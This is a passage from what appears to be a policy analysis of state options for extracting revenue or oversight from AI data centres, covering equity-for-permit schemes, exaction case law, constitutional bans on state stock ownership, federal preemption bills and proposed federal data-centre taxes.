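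The $165 billion is the company's estimate of its total investment, and the county does not lend or owe it. An affiliate or parent of the company buys the bonds, so the corporate group in effect lends money to itself. The arrangement is meant to reduce tax. County-owned land is exempt from property tax, and the company can buy equipment without paying state sales tax.

In return, the company promised the county $300 million over time, or 0.18% of the planned investment. If it spread the payments evenly over 30 years, the county would receive $10 million a year. A public body can therefore own 100% of a data centre on paper and earn less than it would from a small tax. A permit-for-equity law would have to specify the state's rights to profits, votes and information, because nominal ownership does not guarantee them.

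### North Dakota's investment

North Dakota used public money to buy a financial interest in data centres. In September 2025 its Land Board, which invests state trust funds, committed $100 million to a $2.1 billion fund managed by Cloud Capital, or about 5% of the fund. Watching ND's *Is North Dakota's Investment Strategy Fueling Local Turmoil On Data Centers?* alleges a conflict of interest. The author suspects that state officials have not helped local governments in disputes over data centres because new restrictions could reduce the value of the investment.

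The article offers no evidence that the investment changed any decision, and it says there is no way to know whether the fund's holdings are connected to data centres in North Dakota. The financial motive is also weak, because even a rule that cut the whole fund's value by 10% would cost the state $10 million. The suspicion would be much more reasonable if the state owned 5% of a campus near Bismarck, issued its air permit and collected its dividends.

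### Texas Tech's rent and board seat

Texas Tech's lease with Fermi comes closest to the model statute. It runs for 99 years, and the base rent rises from $1.2 million in the first year to $3.5 million in the fifth. Once the first data-centre tenant starts paying Fermi, the university also receives 1% of the appraised value of each data-centre building up to $3 billion, and 0.5% of any value above that. It gets 1% of revenue from electricity sales and 25% of revenue from water sales.

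The university can appoint a non-voting director to Fermi SPE's board with the company's approval. Fermi SPE must provide audited accounts and an annual list of its tenants with the "general nature" of their use of the site. It could name TensorWave on that list, but it need not list who rents TensorWave's chips or what they train. A project description printed by Lubbock Lights refers to Texas Tech's "non-interfering oversight role".

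Rent has so far been safer than shares. Fermi sold its shares to the public at $21 each in October 2025. In August 2026 they traded at $6.90, even after rising 11% on the day Fermi announced the TensorWave lease. If Texas Tech had accepted $30 million of shares at $21 each instead of rent, those shares would have been worth less than $10 million by then. But by the end of 2025, the university had not received any of the rent that depends on appraised values or sales.

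### When a permit condition becomes a taking

Texas Tech could negotiate those terms as a landlord, but a state that issues permits has less freedom. An exaction is something of value that a government demands in return for a land-use permit. Courts restrict exactions so that officials can't avoid paying for property by withholding permits until owners give it away.

The first restriction comes from *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). A couple wanted to replace their beach house with a larger one, and the commission required them to let the public walk across their beachfront in return for a permit. It argued that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court saw no connection between that harm and a path on the other side of the house. It ruled that a permit condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm the project causes.

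*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand. An Oregon city would let a shop owner expand her shop only if she gave up land for flood control and a cycle path. The court held that the city had to show "rough proportionality" between what it demanded and the effects of the expansion. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the court applied both tests to demands for money, and to permits that a government refuses because the applicant won't agree to its terms.

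In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a permit condition isn't exempt from these tests just because a legislature wrote it into law for everyone. California courts had accepted such an exemption when George Sheetz challenged a $23,420 traffic fee on his new home. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether a fee that applies to a whole class of projects needs the same detailed justification as one negotiated with a single owner.

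The model statute would probably fail both tests. Suppose the reference campus needs $100 million of new roads and water pipes. The state could ask the campus's owner for about $100 million, but a permanent 5% share has no relation to that cost. If two campuses caused the same traffic and noise, the more profitable one would pay more.

The state could argue instead that the harm is the risk from models trained on the campus, but owning 5% of a building does nothing to reduce that risk. A fee to pay for inspecting training runs would relate more closely to it, as would the observer in the fifth clause. Even so, a court might doubt that a land-use permit can regulate a tenant's internal affairs.

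States increasingly tie permits and tax benefits to a project's effects on public resources and to community benefits, according to National Law Review's *States Reconsider Data Center Incentives and Permitting*. New York's unsigned moratorium bill, for example, would require data centres to spend money on community benefits. These conditions are easier to defend than a demand for equity. A spending requirement is safest if the state bases the amount on a study of the project's costs to its neighbours.

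These limits apply only to demands, so companies can still offer gifts. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted to block a data centre and the developer sued. The township settled in exchange for benefits that included a few million dollars for emergency services and farmland preservation, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. Once the project was clearly going ahead, the companies offered the city of Saline $10 million for a recreation centre. The mayor had shown them the building but had no permit to withhold from them.

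### State bans on owning company stock

Even if a company gives its shares willingly, the state's constitution may bar the state from keeping them. In the 1830s many American states invested in canals, railways and banks, and several later defaulted on their debts. Voters responded by adding constitutional restrictions, many of which remain in force.

Ohio's constitution bars the state from ever becoming "a joint owner, or stockholder" in any company. Washington State's constitution bars the state from having an interest in company stock. With a few exceptions, California's legislature may not authorise the state or a local government to become a stockholder in a corporation. New York and Texas apply similar bans to local governments, so a county there couldn't take shares in return for its own permit. Public pension funds own a lot of stock, but usually under separate rules.

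The wording matters because many project companies, including Fermi SPE, are limited liability companies, which have members instead of stockholders. A lawyer could argue that a ban on stock in a "corporation" doesn't cover a membership interest, but the argument would be much weaker in Ohio, where the ban extends to joint ownership of any company. Arizona makes an exception for ownership that comes to the state "by operation or provision of law". A statute that gave the state 5% of every project company might qualify, although that reading would let the legislature avoid the ban whenever it liked.

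A state could also argue that a free share doesn't create the risk to public money that the bans were mainly meant to prevent. Rather than rely on that argument, Oregon's voters amended the state constitution in 2002 to let public universities accept shares as payment for their inventions. A state with a strict ban should probably amend its constitution too before it promises a dividend.

### Subsidies, warrants and public land

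A subsidy agreement is the simplest way to avoid the limits on permit conditions. A company can refuse a subsidy and still build, so the state has more freedom to ask for shares in return. A review for the North Dakota Legislature found that Colorado, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and South Dakota had considered new data-centre incentives with conditions on energy, the environment and the workforce. States could also make a share of profits a condition of such incentives.

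Trading a tax exemption for equity might be a poor bargain, though. A 6% sales-tax exemption on the reference campus's computing hardware costs the state an average of $360 million a year, far more than a 5% stake in the project company would earn. The exchange makes sense mainly for a state that intends to give the exemption anyway. It would make even less sense if Congress passed Senator Bernie Moreno's proposal, described in Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*, to tax such incentives at 100%.

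Instead of shares, the state could ask for a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The federal government received warrants when it guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, and sold them for about $311 million in 1983. Texas also took rights to shares in start-ups when it gave them grants through its Emerging Technology Fund, which began in 2005.

A developer could give a state a warrant, which is the right to buy its shares later at today's price. If the warrant covers $1 billion of shares, the state gains $1 billion if the price doubles and loses nothing if it falls. The contract can also have the developer pay the gain in cash, so the state never becomes a stockholder. This might satisfy a constitutional ban on state stock ownership, but the state would get no shareholder vote. A state that wants developers to take fewer risks should not hold warrants,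 because they would give it an incentive to favour gambles that it profits from if they succeed and loses nothing on if they fail.

Leasing public land is legally safer than requiring equity for a permit, since a company that dislikes the terms can build on private land instead. The state can set the rent as a percentage of revenue or value, as Texas Tech did, without taking shares. But the market-participant exception probably wouldn't cover a lease condition about training.

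The state could also impose a tax payable in shares. The Supreme Court said in *Koontz* that its limits on exactions don't apply to ordinary taxes. In the oyster-shell case that Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite, the court called the shells "ordinary articles of commerce". A 5% interest in a single private data centre is harder to describe that way, since it has no regular market. The state's ban on holding stock could still apply. A community trust, like the local owners AI Now Institute has in mind, might be able to hold the interest if the state cannot.

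### A 5% share of the reference campus

This estimate of the state's earnings assumes a project company that owns everything on the reference campus except the computing hardware, property that cost $14 billion. The rent is based on TensorWave's lease, which covers 222 megawatts of total facility power and should bring in about $6.5 billion over 15 years, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease*. That is about $1.95 million per megawatt a year. At the same rate, the reference campus, which has a peak of about 1,300 megawatts including cooling, would bring in $2.5 billion a year.

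A large developer would probably negotiate a lower rent than a young cloud company, so $2 billion is a more cautious assumption. Suppose also that the tenant pays for electricity, and that maintenance, insurance and local taxes cost the project company $300 million a year. It borrows 80% of its $14 billion at 7% interest and repays the loan in equal instalments over 15 years, at $1.23 billion a year. Before income tax, the state's share is:

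5% × ($2 billion − $1.23 billion − $0.3 billion) ≈ $24 million a year.

An electricity tax of about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour would raise the same amount. Virginia's tax, at 1.1 cents, would raise more than three times as much.

The debt makes the state's income very sensitive to the rent. If the rent falls by a quarter, to $1.5 billion, the company can't cover its costs and the state gets nothing. If the rent instead rises by a quarter, the state's income doubles.

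Some project companies also own the chips, and for them the equipment's useful life matters most. Cloud Capital's president told North Dakota that his fund avoids servers because they need replacing every three or four years. Suppose the campus earns $10.2 billion a year from selling computing power, as in the earlier examples, and that Epoch AI's estimates of its annual cost include all payments to lenders. The table compares both kinds of company with the taxes and with Texas Tech's rent formula.

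| What the state receives | Assumption | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a company that owns the buildings | Rent of $1.5 billion | None |
| | Rent of $2 billion | $24 million |
| | Rent of $2.5 billion | $49 million |
| 5% of a company that also owns the chips | Chips last three years | None |
| | Epoch AI's central estimate | $85 million |
| | Chips last seven years | $160 million |
| Virginia's electricity tax | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $77 million |
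| 6% sales tax on computing hardware | Replacement every five years | $360 million |
| Texas Tech's rent formula | $14 billion of buildings | $85 million to $140 million |

Texas Tech's formula gives a range because its lower rate starts at $3 billion per building, so the result depends on whether the $14 billion is one building or five of equal value. An ordinary property tax would also raise more than the share in the buildings. Progress and Poverty gives Loudoun County's 2025 rate as $0.805 per $100 of value, which would raise about $113 million a year if the county assessed all $14 billion as real estate.

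The public would gain little from a share in the buildings if AI became enormously profitable, although the prospect of such a gain is the usual argument for shares. A 15-year lease sets the rent in advance, so if the tenant's revenue tripled, the developer and the cloud company would keep the gain. The state would still lose money if the tenant went bankrupt. Its share would raise more than Virginia's tax only if the rent exceeded about $3.1 billion.

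Loans within the corporate group could also reduce the state's $24 million. If the parent company supplied the $11.2 billion loan and charged 12% instead of 7%, the project company would owe $1.64 billion a year. The state would then receive less than $3 million, while the corporate group would earn about as much as before. A charge of 1.2% of the rent would raise the same $24 million as the share, and the owner could not reduce it by inflating interest costs. The owner could still charge an affiliated tenant too little rent, so an independent appraisal, like the one in Texas Tech's lease, is a better base for the charge.

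If the state mainly wants a say in AI development, it should require a board observer separately from the building permit. A legislature could make admitting an observer to board meetings on safety a condition of filing the disclosure statements that New York and Illinois will soon require. The rule would then apply to the company that trains the models, wherever its servers are. The legislature would also need to let the observer report dangers to the state's AI regulator. Texas Tech's director must follow the company's confidentiality policies, so a state observer on the same terms might learn of a dangerous model and be unable to warn anyone.

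## Federal preemption and federal taxes on data centres

Congress could override a state law that required a developer to admit a board observer, because federal law prevails over state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, as it did with discriminatory internet taxes. Without an express clause, a court can still strike down a state law if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's aims. Congress could also weaken a state's bargaining position without preempting its laws, by taxing the same data centres itself.

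### The ten-year ban in the 2025 House bill

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or AI systems. The bill defined an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates even partly using AI. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report from an advocacy group that opposed the ban, argues that this definition covered data centres. The National Conference of State Legislatures also warned at the time that states would lose authority over data-centre permits, construction and operation.

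Under an exception in the clause, states could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, such as faster zoning, but not if those laws also imposed a tax or fee on AI that didn't apply to comparable technology. A tax unrelated to deployment would have been void only if it limited, restricted or regulated AI. Center for American Progress Action therefore overstates the clause's reach when it describes a ban on any tax aimed at AI data centres. A court would probably have struck down a $500 million charge on a training run and upheld an ordinary sales tax on servers. A ruling on Virginia's electricity tax would have been harder to predict, and companies could have sued the state over it.

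The Senate first rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the final law didn't include it.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main terms of Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money in a federal broadband programme that was left over for purposes other than building networks.

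The order also called for a federal law to preempt state AI laws, but exempted state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. According to The Regulatory Review, the Center for American Progress warns that this exemption applies only to the proposed federal law. The threat to broadband money has no such exemption, so officials could in principle call a data-centre tax an onerous AI law and withhold the money. Trump seems open to local charges. In November 2026 he told communities to "make them pay you" but not to shut data centres out, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

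An executive order can't void a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, but the state replaced the act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November no court had ruled on the task force's or the commission's theories.

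The administration had more success in February 2026, when the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring it back. A state can evidently resist this kind of pressure if its legislators think voters will support them.

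### The preemption bills alive in December 2026

The House discussion draft of June 2026, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against many other state measures.

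Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which applies to developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose risks, report incidents or undergo outside audits. Laws that apply to businesses generally would remain in force, as would rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and terms for state purchases. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws, which governors have already signed.

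The FRONTIER Act has a stronger constitutional basis than the 2025 ban. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't simply forbid states to pass laws, and that preemption must rest on federal rights or duties for private parties. The FRONTIER Act imposes such duties on developers. Defenders of the 2025 ban would have had to argue that it gave companies a federal right to operate AI without state interference.

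On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Under floor preemption, somebody would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. A safety-research minimum probably would be, but a token tax and a duty to report incidents can't be ranked by how protective they are.

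The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

### How exposed each instrument is

The closer a state law comes to regulating how a company builds its models, the greater the risk that Congress will preempt it. The table compares the instruments under the broadest recent proposal, the 2025 ban, and the narrowest, the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Instrument | How it reads | Under the 2025 ban | Under the FRONTIER Act |
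|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on permits | Land-use and environmental rule | Disputed | Safe |
| Ending a sales-tax exemption | General tax | Probably safe | Safe |
| Virginia's electricity tax | Tax on a type of building | Disputed | Safe |
| Token tax | Tax on AI | Exposed | Probably safe |
| Training-compute tax | Tax on building AI models | Exposed | Probably safe |
| Minimum share of compute for safety research | Rule on AI developers | Exposed | Publication and audits exposed |
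| In-state safety research | Rule on AI developers | Exposed, unless it is only a subsidy | Publication and audits exposed |
| Equity for a permit | Land-use condition | Disputed | Safe, except for the board observer |

The research duty is the most vulnerable to preemption. Even the FRONTIER Act could void the clauses that make developers publish their safety research and submit it to an auditor. The 10% minimum might survive, but without those clauses the state would have no good way to check whether a developer had met it. The vulnerable part of the model permit statute is the observer at board meetings on safety, the only part that would give the public much insight into AI development.

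A state is safest from federal preemption when it acts as a landlord. In the Boston Harbor case of 1993, the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement on a construction project it was paying for, because the agency was acting as an owner. Federal law would have stopped the state from regulating labour relations in the same way. Rent from a data centre on public land should be safe for the same reason, but a lease that controls how the tenant trains its models looks more like regulation.

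### Wyden's tax on receipts

The federal tax proposals would leave state laws in force but tax the same companies. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Senate's tax committee in 2027, published a plan in August 2026 and later a draft bill. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a tax on operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". The draft bill still doesn't specify the rate but would set a higher one for data centres that serve the largest cloud and AI companies, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

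Wyden's staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that don't sell to the largest companies. All operators except the largest companies would also get a discount for equipment installed before 2024. If a fifth of a data centre's assets were that old, its tax would be a fifth lower. The tax would therefore fall mainly on new data centres built for AI and much less on older ones.

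A developer that trains models on its own campus has no receipts from customers, so the white paper proposes a minimum taxable amount based on the campus's costs plus a profit margin. The company would pay tax on the higher of that amount and its real receipts. The rule might apply to any operator with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, which the reference campus exceeds on its own. If the minimum were $10.2 billion, the amount the campus earns in the earlier examples, a 3% tax would cost $306 million a year even if the developer sold nothing. Wyden's tax would therefore cover a training campus that a token tax misses, but it would tax safety research the same as building a stronger model.

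Because the 3% charge applies to receipts rather than profit, it would take 18% of the reference campus's profit but 60% of the profit of an operator with a 5% margin. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that total taxes could exceed 100% of a data centre's profits in some parts of the country. Wyden's staff expect construction to continue and don't present the tax as a way to slow AI. They want the money mainly to help people whom AI harms economically.

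### Gallego's 10% and Moreno's 100%

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has proposed a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue, Mayer Brown reports. An operator with a margin below 10% would lose money unless it raised its prices. The proposal goes well beyond his earlier position, reported in NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*, which was to end tax breaks and make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause.

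Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, would instead tax data centres on whatever state and local governments give them. States could still offer incentives, but a 100% federal tax would cancel their value to the company (Staver, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*, 2026). Moreno had earlier criticised a $4.5 million exemption that Ohio gave for an expansion with ten permanent jobs. He has since introduced his proposal as the RECLAIM Act, which applies to large AI data centres and would also deny them federal incentives (Akin, *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026).

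A 6% sales-tax exemption saves the reference campus an average of $360 million a year. Under Moreno's plan, the company would owe all of that to the federal government. The state would gain nothing from the exemption, so it would do better to end it and collect the money itself.

### What is left for a state to bargain with

The most a developer would offer a state for a quick permit depends on the profit it would lose by waiting. The next table shows how each tax changes that maximum for the reference campus, which earns $1.7 billion a year before these taxes. The table assumes the developer can't raise its prices and that an equivalent site elsewhere would open six months later.

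| | Yearly cost | Profit left | Most it would pay to avoid a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal tax | None | $1.7 billion | $850 million |
| Wyden, at an assumed 3% | $306 million | $1.39 billion | $697 million |
| Moreno, on a 6% sales-tax exemption | $360 million | $1.34 billion | $670 million |
| Gallego, at 10% | $1.02 billion | $680 million | $340 million |

Wyden's and Gallego's taxes would reduce how much a state could demand from a developer in shares, research or rent. They wouldn't make any state more attractive than another, because the developer would owe the same amount everywhere.

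Under Moreno's tax, Indiana could no longer use a 50-year exemption to attract a campus from Virginia, so Virginia could charge its ordinary sales tax with less fear of relocation. But states could also no longer trade exemptions for local research or a share of profits, because a developer that gave up something for a $360 million exemption and then paid $360 million in federal tax would be worse off than with no deal. States could still offer faster permit reviews, which aren't a financial incentive, though a cheap lease of public land might be.

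### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will start 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a preemption law would need at least four Republicans. A tax can pass with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, but Trump could veto it. Even if every Democrat voted to override the veto, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

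Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a separate data-centre tax but could add one to a larger bill. The next highway programme needs more than $100 billion in new revenue, and the debt limit will need raising in the second half of 2027. Trump also wants to extend tax cuts that expire at the end of 2028, which gives the Democrats bargaining power.

Withdrawing federal tax breaks has better prospects than any of the new taxes. Akin notes that members of both parties have proposed it, and cites an estimate that ending one of these breaks, the immediate write-off of investment in AI data centres, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Both law firms sell advice on such legislation and may be inclined to stress the danger, but Moreno's bill shows that the issue has Republican support.

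### Whether states should wait for Congress

The argument for a national tax is that, unlike a state tax, developers can't avoid it by choosing another state. That matters because, by JLARC's estimate, about half of Virginia's data-centre activity depends on the state's tax exemption. Industry wants national rules for a different reason. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that varying state requirements are hard for companies, especially small ones, to follow (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a weak objection to the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

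A national tax can still push construction abroad. Representative Ted Lieu, the likely chairman of a new House committee on AI if the Democrats create one, has warned that blocking data centres at home would do the same. Wyden's white paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, though it includes a commitment to tax data centres in space. In November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres in other countries, but gave no details.

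States reply that Congress hasn't acted and that it learns from those who have. On the panel Keith reports, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. There is some evidence that Congress learns from states. The FRONTIER Act uses the 10²⁶ threshold that California put into law first, and covers the same subjects as the state laws. In August, six weeks after Virginia's electricity tax took effect, Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a federal one in the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*. Techstrong.it gives its rate as 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, close to Virginia's 1.1 cents, and the tax also covers electricity that companies generate themselves. Salinas can use Virginia's experience with meters and collection, whether or not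 she copied its tax.

A Virginia tax can't show Congress how much a national tax would slow AI, because any fall in the state's computing may be offset by growth elsewhere. A state experiment is more informative about revenue and administration than about total compute.

Congress could also let data centres credit state taxes against a national tax, as it did for estates. In 1924 Florida banned inheritance taxes in its constitution, partly to attract rich residents. Two years later, Congress let estates use state death taxes to offset up to 80% of their federal tax. Florida's ban then saved most large estates very little, because the federal government collected what the state didn't. The Supreme Court rejected Florida's challenge in 1927. With the same credit against a 3% federal tax on receipts, a state could charge the reference campus up to $245 million a year without increasing the campus's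 total tax bill. Virginia's $77 million electricity tax would be well below that limit, and Indiana would gain nothing by charging less. Wyden's white paper doesn't propose such a credit.

### "Right to compute" laws

Some states want to limit their own power to regulate computing. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It bars government from restricting the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources, including hardware, software and algorithms, unless the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The law also requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

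Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes these laws, say that government should regulate harmful conduct, not computing capacity itself. They criticise California's vetoed SB 1047 for basing duties on model size, although they accept that its thresholds were meant for the largest developers. By spring 2026, legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire had introduced similar bills.

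Under Montana's law, an agency that limited the size of training runs would have to justify the limit in court. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is clearly a compelling interest, but the agency would struggle to show that its limit was narrowly tailored while nobody knows which models are dangerous. A blanket moratorium on data centres would face a similar problem. An ordinary sales tax probably doesn't restrict the use of computing, but a training tax high enough to stop large runs might.

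The law is much less of an obstacle to the legislature that passed it, because it is an ordinary statute and a later one could create an exception for a compute tax or a safety-research duty. New Hampshire considered a constitutional amendment that would also have bound future legislatures, but the state's House rejected it.
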